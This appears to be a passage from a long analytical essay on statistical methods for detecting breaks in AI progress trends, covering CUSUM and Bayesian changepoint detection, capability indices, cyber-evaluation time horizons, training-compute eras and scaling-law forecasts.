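The jump with a new slope is the best of the four, with a Bayes factor of about 16 over the hinge, even though its k includes a parameter for the date. In this record the hinge can't date the break either. Any day between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, almost a year apart, fits equally well, because the first segment only has to pass through GPT-4. The quadratic's poor result also depends heavily on GPT-4. In the older record, which includes models from before GPT-4, the quadratic was nearly as good as the hinge. But those early scores are very uncertain, and one of them has a 90% interval 33 points wide.

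A jump in the frontier could come from a second kind of model overtaking the first. In the simplest version, non-reasoning models kept improving at their old pace while reasoning models started higher and improved faster. But non-reasoning records also sped up, from 2.3 points a year across the first five (up to June 2024) to about 9.5 across the next five (September 2024 to February 2025). Five scores over five months are weak evidence, especially with intervals up to 13 points wide. If the difference is real, something sped up progress in both kinds of model.

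### The sigmoid hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same history is compatible with progress that is about to level off. They took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. They estimated that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They presented the result as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

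The ceiling it implies was much too low. The best horizons around June 2025 were between 90 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, before the paper, but wasn't among the 15 models. It had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same version of METR's tasks.

The curve had fitted well because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with its horizon of 162 minutes, counts about 900 times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4, with its horizon of 5.4 minutes. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. On a log scale, the growth rate of a sigmoid is δ₁(1 − h/γ), which can only fall as h rises. The doubling time of a single sigmoid therefore can't shorten, in 2024 or at any other date. METR also cautions that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small differences in the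 data can lead to very different ceilings.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, with separate sigmoids for base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The reasoning term applies only to reasoning models, so it can produce a burst of growth when they arrive. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's projections are similar to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026, then level off. They have also been too low so far. A seven-month doubling time starting from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes gives about eight hours for April 2026, about half of what METR measured. On METR's new tasks, some capabilities were still improving exponentially in November 2026.

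This counts against the fitted dates and ceilings more than against the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues argue that reasoning gave a temporary boost and that progress will slow unless another breakthrough of the same size follows. The same idea with a higher ceiling would fit everything measured so far, so a break test on past results can't rule it out.

### From a date to a cause

Changepoint methods don't directly show what caused a break. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (2026) found several breaks in 72 published measurements of the helium made in the early universe, and it makes the same point about its own results. With AI, the plausible causes (reasoning training, more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning) arrived close together in time.

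An exact date would help rule out some of the possible causes. If progress sped up in April 2024, the release of o1-mini in September can't have caused it, although labs may already have been using some of the same training methods. But the estimates range from early 2023 to October 2024, depending on the data and the type of model fitted.

Comparing models that differ mainly in reasoning training gives better evidence about the cause of the break than its date does. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of DeepSeek-V3, using about 18% more training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with V3's 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B; the reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other 139.0. These gains of about six points are close to the 4.7-point gap between the two trend lines in September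 2024, so reasoning training could explain a jump of that size. The gains don't explain why the frontier has since risen 14 points a year.

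## Watching for a break as new results arrive

The April 2024 break was found by searching past results, and models released long afterwards helped to date it. Someone following AI progress live doesn't have those later results. After each new model, they must either declare a change or wait for another result, and if the pace has changed, waiting delays its detection.

Suppose an analyst checks after every new result whether the average deviation from the trend differs from zero, using a 5% test each time. If the trend hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five checks and 19% after ten, and it keeps rising towards 100%. Methods for live monitoring therefore control how often false alarms occur over the whole series of checks.

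### Adding up small surprises

The statistician E. S. Page published the best-known method, the cumulative sum or *CUSUM*, in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far results have exceeded the forecast:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the standardised score of result t, the number of forecast standard deviations by which it beat the baseline. The running total starts at zero. The analyst subtracts the *allowance* k from every score, so ordinary noise tends to pull the total down. The total can't fall below zero, so a poor run long ago doesn't offset a good run now. The analyst declares a change when the total passes a threshold h.

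With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, seven invented scores give the following totals:

| Result | Standardised score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The highest score here is 2.0, so no single result reaches the 2.33 needed for a one-sided 1% test. The alarm comes from five fairly high scores in a row. The CUSUM total was last at zero after the second result, which roughly dates the change to between the second and third results.

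The allowance determines which size of change the method detects best. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, recommends setting it to half the shift the analyst wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. In that case, z − 0.5 is exactly the natural logarithm of the ratio between a score's probability after the shift and its probability before it. The final total is 4.6, so the last five scores are e^4.6, or about 100, times more probable if the average rose by one standard deviation after the second result than if nothing changed. This ratio somewhat overstates the evidence for a change, because the method picks the most favourable starting point.

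### How long an alarm takes

Two numbers describe a monitoring rule. Its *average run length* is the mean number of results between false alarms when nothing has changed, and its *detection delay* is the number of results between a real change and the alarm. SAS, a statistical software company, publishes a standard table of both for the one-sided CUSUM. With an allowance of 0.5 it gives:

| Threshold | Average run length | Delay for a shift of 0.5 SD | Delay for 1 SD | Delay for 2 SD |
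|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

An analyst who also wants to detect slowdowns needs a second total for low scores. Tracking both totals halves the average run length at a threshold of 4, from 335 results to 168.

The CUSUM detects small shifts sooner than a test that judges each score separately, but it detects large shifts slightly later. A single-score test with the same average run length of 335 would raise an alarm at a score of about 2.75. It would take 25 results on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, three times as many as the CUSUM. For a shift of three standard deviations, it would take 1.7 results, compared with 2.2 for the CUSUM. Someone who worries about both slow drifts and sudden leaps could run both tests, but would get more false alarms.

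In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how far any method could improve on this. He considered the average delay after the least favourable run of results before the change, and showed that for long average run lengths the shortest achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I

where I is the KL divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. For a shift of δ standard deviations in bell-shaped data, I is δ²/2. George Moustakides later proved that the CUSUM achieves the shortest possible delay by this worst-case standard.

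The formula leaves out a constant, so it isn't accurate for any particular threshold. At a threshold of 4, it gives a delay of 11.6 results, while the table gives 8.4. But it predicts well how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms 2.8 times rarer, and both the formula and the table give 2.0 extra results of delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add about 4.6 results to the delay.

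Delays counted in results can be long in calendar time. Epoch AI's reasoning-model frontier had 13 points between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. At that rate, a delay of 8.4 results lasts more than 14 months, and a shift of half a standard deviation would take nearly four years to detect. False alarms would be about 50 years apart, so a threshold of 4 is probably stricter than most people watching AI would want.

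These delays apply to a one-off jump, and a jump of one standard deviation is small. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (a scatter of 1.2 plus some uncertainty about the line), such a jump equals less than six weeks of progress. A change of slope is easier to detect because the excess keeps growing. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, each new frontier result would on average add two points to the excess. Without noise, the standardised scores would be 1.3, 2.7 and 4.0, and the total would rise to 0.8, 3.0 and then 6.5, triggering the alarm at the third result, about five months after the change. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a software package, calculates average run lengths for both drifts like this and jumps.

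### Keeping every possible start date

A CUSUM gives an alarm or no alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that instead calculates the probability that the trend has changed and updates the forecast to match. The method tracks the *run length*, the number of results since the last change. The analyst never knows this number for certain, so the method keeps a probability for every possible value.

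The analyst also has to choose a *hazard rate*, H, the probability that a run ends after any given result. It can depend on how long the run has lasted:

H(τ) = P(run lasts exactly τ results) / P(run lasts at least τ results)

In the simplest version the hazard rate is constant at 1/λ, where λ is the average number of results between changes. Each new result then leads to five steps:

1. For each possible run length, calculate the probability density π of the new result, using only the results in that run.
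2. *Growth*: multiply each run length's probability by π and by 1 − H. This covers the case in which the run continues, so its length increases by one.
3. *Reset*: multiply each run length's probability by π and by H, and add up the products. The sum covers the case in which the run ends here and its length returns to zero.
4. Divide all these numbers by their total, so that they sum to 100%.
5. Forecast the next result by averaging the forecasts from every run length, weighted by their new probabilities.

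The seven invented scores show what the hazard rate does. Suppose that under the old trend the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that after a change the new average comes from a bell curve centred on zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the probability that a change has happened by each result:

| Result | Score | λ = 50 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1% | 7% |
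| 2 | −0.5 | 3% | 13% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 15% | 52% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 27% | 71% |
| 7 | 2.0 | 61% | 92% |

At the pace of the reasoning frontier, a λ of 10 means a break about every 17 months, and a λ of 50 means one about every seven years. Before seeing any scores, an observer who assumes a λ of 10 would give a 52% chance of a break within seven results, and one who assumes a λ of 50 would give 13%. The seven scores multiply the odds of a break by about ten in both cases, so the observers end up far apart only because they started with different beliefs about how often trends break.

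Past data can hardly settle which value of λ is right. If the ECI frontier has had one break in 18 results, a 90% interval for the hazard rate runs from one break every four results to one every 350. For comparison, Adams and MacKay set λ to 250 for daily returns on the Dow Jones index, or about one change per trading year, and to 1,000 weeks for fatal explosions in British coal mines. A monitor of AI progress should probably report the result for several values of λ.

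After the seventh score, the forecast for the eighth rises from zero to 0.7 standard deviations with a λ of 50, and to 0.9 with a λ of 10. Both forecasts are below the average of the last five scores, 1.42, because they still include some weight on the possibility that nothing has changed. The new run most probably starts at the third result, as in the CUSUM.

An alarm should depend on the total probability that the current run began after the baseline period, rather than on the probability that the run length is exactly zero. With a constant hazard rate H, the probability of a zero run length is always H, however surprising the latest result, because the algorithm scores that result as part of the existing run and a reset affects only the results that follow. Evidence of a change appears later, as predictions based on short runs become better than those based on the long one.

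Adams and MacKay also assume that the data within a run are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the distribution after a change is unrelated to the one before. Neither assumption suits a capability trend. After a slope change, the excess over the old line grows with every result instead of scattering around a new average, and progress continues from the level already reached. An analyst can fix this by giving each run its own line, with a prior that keeps the new line's starting point close to the end of the old one. The algorithm allows this because it tracks run lengths separately from the model that supplies π.

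The *Shiryaev–Roberts* method lies between the other two. It uses the same likelihood ratios as the CUSUM but adds up the evidence for every possible start date instead of keeping only the best one:

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × (probability of the score after a change / probability before)

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is the limit of a Bayesian method as the hazard rate approaches zero, so it needs no estimate of how often trends break. A threshold of about 190 gives roughly the same average run length as the CUSUM with a threshold of 4. For a shift of one standard deviation, the procedure's statistic R reaches 58 at the sixth of the seven scores and 264 at the seventh, so both methods signal at the seventh result.

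### A simulated acceleration

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* directly tests how soon an observer could detect faster AI progress. The researchers simulated AI models whose capability rose steadily and then sped up, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate. In one example, they spread 600 models and 30 benchmarks over the decade from 2020, with the acceleration beginning in 2027. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

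From these scores alone, they estimated every model's capability, then fitted a hinge to the frontier and applied their slope-ratio threshold. They varied three things:

- the size of the acceleration (two, four or eight times the old rate)
- the noise in capabilities, from half to four times a baseline level
- the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all of them)

With the baseline level of noise, and with all models speeding up, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most, with detection taking 4.1 times as long on average at the highest level as at the lowest. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, although larger changes are normally much easier to detect. This may be because the procedure needs a certain number of models after the bend to estimate the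 new slope, whatever that slope is.

This speed came with a false-alarm rate that averaged 38%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would raise a false alarm in less than 4% of 13-result records. Epoch AI's summary of the work describes the detection as reliable but doesn't mention the false alarms. The paper itself describes the procedure more cautiously, as an ad hoc way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggests that methods from sequential testing might do better.

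The simulation was also easier than real monitoring. Sixty models a year is realistic, but the simulated errors were independent and the speed-up began on a single day. In a more gradual acceleration, the excess would grow more slowly at first, and any of these methods would take longer to detect it.

### Uneven gaps and shared errors

Average run lengths treat results as evenly spaced, but the gaps between reasoning-model records ranged from 16 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3) to 104 days (o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro). If the pace had doubled at the start of either gap, the next result would have been only 0.6 points above the old trend line after 16 days, but four points above it after 104 days. An unsurprising result two weeks after the last record is therefore weak evidence that the trend hasn't changed.

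In the Bayesian method, the analyst can allow for uneven gaps between results by making the hazard rate depend on the time elapsed. If breaks occur every seven years on average, the chance of one is 0.6% during a 16-day gap and 4% during a 104-day gap. The CUSUM has no such setting. An analyst could score the best available model on the first of each month instead of scoring each new record. This would also capture stalls, but it would count the same model several times.

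Dependent errors make false alarms more frequent because one piece of luck raises several scores. Counting a model more than once is an extreme case, but frontier points have dependent errors even when each model counts only once. Roughly, a correlation of 0.25 between successive results, fading over longer gaps, would cut the CUSUM's average run length from 335 to 100 or fewer. The published tables therefore understate how often false alarms would occur with AI data. It is safer to choose the threshold by simulating frontier records with realistic correlations and counting the false alarms.

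The baseline is another source of shared error. If the fitted slope is too low, every later forecast will be too low, and the CUSUM will climb even though the trend hasn't changed. For the five-point baseline that ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forecast errors for o1-mini and o1 have a correlation of about 0.4 if the old trend continues.

Refitting the line after every result removes this correlation. Robert Brown, James Durbin and James Evans based a test on such one-step forecasts in 1975. But a line that keeps updating also absorbs the change it should reveal. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores show how much this matters:

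| Baseline | Score for o1-mini | Total | Score for o1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 (alarm) |
| Refitted after o1-mini | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The scores are smaller than the raw standardised gaps (4.8 for o1-mini) because they allow for uncertainty in the estimated scatter. Each score is the point on a standard normal curve with the same tail probability as the gap. With the frozen line, the CUSUM signals in December 2024, three months after the first reasoning models appeared. With the refitted line, it signals later, because o1 was 9.5 points above a forecast that o1-mini had already raised, and the estimated scatter had more than doubled. For short records, it seems better to freeze the baseline and raise the threshold to allow for the shared error.

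### Choosing a new baseline after an alarm

After an alarm, the old baseline is no longer a good guide, but there are few results to build a new one from. Suppose the ECI frontier settles on a new line with a scatter of 1.2 points. At the usual spacing, the standard error of the slope would be about 6 points a year after three results and 1.3 after eight. For most of the first year, it would be hard to tell the old rate from double that rate using a line fitted only to new results.

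The results that triggered the alarm exaggerate the change. If a CUSUM with these settings takes five results to climb from zero past 4, those results must average above 1.3, even if the alarm is false. An analyst who refits the trend to them will always find a large shift, so they should check the new baseline against later results. If they restart the CUSUM, they can use the *fast initial response* version, one of the schemes in iTeh Standards' *Control charts*. It starts the total partway to the threshold, so a continuing problem triggers a second alarm sooner.

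The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to revise its baseline repeatedly. In November 2025, it estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from AISI, ranks these two April 2026 results among the largest jumps the institute has seen since it began testing.

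Each revision of the baseline changes what counts as a surprise. Over six months, a doubling time of 8 months implies growth by a factor of 1.7, and one of 4.7 months implies a factor of 2.4. A model that tripled the horizon in that time would be 80% above the first forecast but only 24% above the second. An observer who adopts a steeper baseline after every high result may never see a large surprise, even if progress keeps speeding up. Scoring each new model against the retired baselines as well as the current one avoids this problem.

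AISI checked that its February estimate didn't depend on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range describes how stable the fit to past results was, and the next two models were still well above the trend. As with METR's doubling times, the starting date can matter more than any single model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. If AISI's November estimate drew on earlier models than its February one, part of the apparent speed-up between them came from the change in starting date.

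By April, the test was also almost too easy to measure the newest models. AISI's suite contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per task, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare horizons over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. A CUSUM can then record that a model was above the forecast, but not by how much.

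AISI's results changed even without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. No earlier model had completed the harder one. A monitoring rule has to specify whether an updated version's result is added to the earlier one or replaces it. If it is added, one strong model can raise the total twice.

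AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed every attempt. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April, which makes the April results less likely to have been outliers. But a modest gain in ability can take models from always failing a single range to always solving it, so this result can't provide the next point on a time-horizon chart or show how steep the new trend is.

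## Applying the methods to training compute and training runs

The trend lines so far plot capability against time. A model can score far above such a line simply because its developer used far more *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). An analyst can look for breaks in the trend of training compute itself and test whether a model did better than expected from its compute.

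### From a 3.4-month doubling to three eras

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Its 15 systems ran from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017, and training compute grew more than 300,000-fold over that period. According to the caption that AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough information to estimate the compute used.

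Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and divided the history into three trends:

| Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
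| Large-scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so OpenAI had described those years fairly well. But OpenAI's trend was a poor forecast. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run of May 2020 would have used about 600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

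The speed-up around 2010, when researchers turned to deep learning, is a slope change by a factor of nearly four. It hardly depends on the exact date, because starting the second period in 2012 gives almost the same doubling time. The large-scale trend is more doubtful. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that companies began a separate line of very large models in late 2015, about 100 times above the rest. To decide which models belonged to it, they compared each model's compute, C, with that of models published within two years of it:

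Z = (log C − average log C of those models) / their standard deviation

They counted a model as large-scale if Z was at least 0.76. They chose this threshold to match the set of large models they had first picked out by eye.

With a threshold that low, some models will count as "large-scale" in almost any data. In a single bell curve, 22% of points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 24% of models (19 of 79) that passed the test between 2016 and 2022. Splitting one bell curve at that point also creates a gap between the two groups' averages. If compute varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16), models above the cut will average about 100 times the compute of those below it. The rule could therefore have produced two trends, about 100-fold apart, from one population.

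Sevilla and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.54 and 0.6, and the doubling time of the large-scale group stayed between 10 and 12 months. But the doubling time could be just as stable if the threshold split a single population. Spending is better evidence for a separate group, since AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, far more than expected from earlier budgets. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

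### Breaks that depend on the choice of models

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 estimates and had replaced the Z rule with a simpler one, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it was released. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the new rule gives growth of 5.3 times a year, compared with 3.7 under the old one. Over a decade, these rates compound to about 17 million times and half a million times, respectively.

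The choice of models also decides whether there is a break. Epoch AI fitted a single line, a line with one bend, and two lines with a jump between them, and compared them by BIC, where lower is better:

| Models included | Single line | One bend | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 1361.3 |
| Ten largest at release | 239.3 | 201.4 | 195.1 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 222.4 | 201.5 | 203.2 |

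A single line fits the data for all notable models best. For the largest models, the trend clearly bends around 2018, when growth slowed. The bend's 38-point advantage in the second row corresponds to a Bayes factor of more than 100 million, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the entries in a running top ten, like frontier points, aren't independent.

The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include two AlphaGo systems, Master and Zero. Growth after the bend is 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times a year without them. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went on simulating games to generate training data. That is a reasonable argument, but an analyst who makes it after seeing the chart is also choosing the size of the slowdown.

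Revising a single estimate can change a trend as much as dropping a model. Epoch AI's model-by-model table, which runs to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implies about 300 times more. On the lower figure, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest model in the table when it appeared. Growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero falls from 300,000 times to about 1,400 times, and the doubling time rises from 3.4 months to 5.8 months. That is almost exactly the doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for regular models. Epoch AI doesn't explain the revision in the table, but the new figure may leave out the compute used for the simulated games.

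Language models provide another misleading break in trend. Their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but they started far below the largest AI systems of the time. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the rest of the field. The sharp slowdown in data on language models alone mostly reflected the end of catching up.

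### Why the compute record is weaker now

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. A growth rate based on many models can be fairly precise even when the compute estimate for each model is poor, but a surprise score for a new model depends on the estimate for that model.

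Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out three levels of confidence for its database. The last column converts each error into time, at growth of 5 times a year:

| Label | 90% interval | Equivalent error in time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 26 months |

Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is in the speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If compute had grown 4 times a year from GPT-3, a model released in March 2023 would have used about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is twice that. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because the estimate's 90% interval is compatible with any growth rate from 1.3 to 15 times a year. Even if growth accelerated from 5 to 25 times a year, a model released a year later would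 be 0.7 orders of magnitude above the old trend, which is less than one standard deviation of a speculative estimate.

Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. A model whose compute was estimated this way will look on trend against compute whatever happened in its training, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any comparison between compute and benchmarks.

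The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. If the compute used in the largest run kept growing fivefold each year, it would have reached around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether growth has slowed or whether companies no longer publish enough for an estimate. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that the companies know these figures and could release them immediately.

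The relationship between training compute and capability has also changed. Labs first *pre-train* a language model to predict text, then *post-train* it, increasingly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that labs used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, but the reasoning methods of late 2024 let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. GPT-5 therefore outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, probably with less compute in its final training run.

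A shift like this can produce a break in total compute even if the growth rates of pre-training and post-training stay the same. Suppose a run starts with 99 units of pre-training compute and one of post-training. Pre-training stays constant, while post-training grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites for reasoning training. The total goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. On a chart, the total would look almost flat at first and then rise sharply, although post-training grew at a constant rate throughout. Epoch AI expected post-training to grow that fast for not much more than a year, after which it would account for most of the cost.

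Labs also use much of their compute outside the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A lab may also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total. The compute used to run a model also matters more than it did. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a 4.6-fold rise in capacity for running AI agents over a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Two models with identical training compute can now get different scores because one spends longer on each answer.

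A limit on the length of training runs could cause a break in the compute trend that analysts can anticipate. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. If labs don't add chips faster to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Even with estimates in the confident group, the gap between the old trend and the new one would take about two years to reach one standard deviation of the error in a single model's estimate.

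### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A lab knows its own training compute, which is a better baseline for predictions than the date. It trains a series of small models, fits a curve called a *scaling law* to their results, and uses the curve to predict how a large run with the same methods will turn out.

The result it predicts is usually the *loss*. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. Loss is therefore an average surprisal, measured in nats, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

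L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937 nats. Training it took roughly 6 × N × D, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

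Suppose a lab trains a model of this size and gets a loss of 1.897, which is 0.04 nats below the forecast. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.01, the standardised gap is 4. With a known standard deviation, the tail probability is 1 in 32,000, or 15 bits of surprisal. If the lab instead estimated the standard deviation from a few small runs that left three degrees of freedom, the tail probability is 1 in 71, or 6.2 bits.

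A lab can also express the residual as extra compute, much as *months ahead of trend* expresses a gap in time. To lower the predicted loss by 0.04, the lab would have to multiply both parameters and tokens by 1.8, which takes 3.2 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is about nine months of scaling. The curve is so flat at this size that even a small drop in loss takes much more compute.

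OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a simpler curve, L = aC^b + c, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss on its internal code closely matched the prediction. With six small runs spaced a factor of ten apart, and a known value of c, the standard deviation of a forecast 10,000 times beyond the largest run is only 1.9 times the scatter of the points. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape, which can't be confirmed from the small runs.

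Even a careful fit can be overconfident. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published chart and refitted the same formula. Their parameters give Chinchilla a loss of 1.974, compared with 1.937 from the original fit. The difference is nearly as large as the four-standard-deviation surprise in the example. They also calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the original ones would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

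### A fault in a run or a better model

During training, the loss sometimes jumps upwards and then recovers. This *loss spike* is an outlier relative to the run's own recent history, and it means the model has temporarily got worse. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM*, describe about 20 spikes in the training of Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike, skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and continued training, and the spike didn't return. When they trained a different saved copy on the skipped batches, the loss didn't spike, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes.

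Engineers therefore need two baselines. To catch a fault, ideally within minutes, they compare the current loss with the loss a few hundred steps earlier in the same run. To judge whether a model is unexpectedly good, they compare its final loss with the scaling law. Mixing up the two baselines produces false surprises. For example, an unfinished run will look worse than a law fitted to finished runs predicts, because developers usually shrink the size of each update towards the end of training, which lowers the loss.

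If a finished model beats its forecast, the cause could be better training data, a better design, test questions that leaked into the training data, or an underestimate of the compute. Loss is also comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text, so outsiders who compare different labs' models have to use benchmark scores.

Epoch AI describes DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, as the best open pre-trained model of its time, trained with about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. Epoch AI also estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for an equally good model by a factor of 3 each year. Over the five months between the largest Llama 3 model and DeepSeek-V3, that would explain a factor of about 1.6. The remaining factor of six or seven is larger than the 3-fold error of a confident estimate but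 within the 10-fold error of a likely one.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in useful abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not predict it. GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If abilities really appear this way, no baseline fitted to smaller models can predict them.

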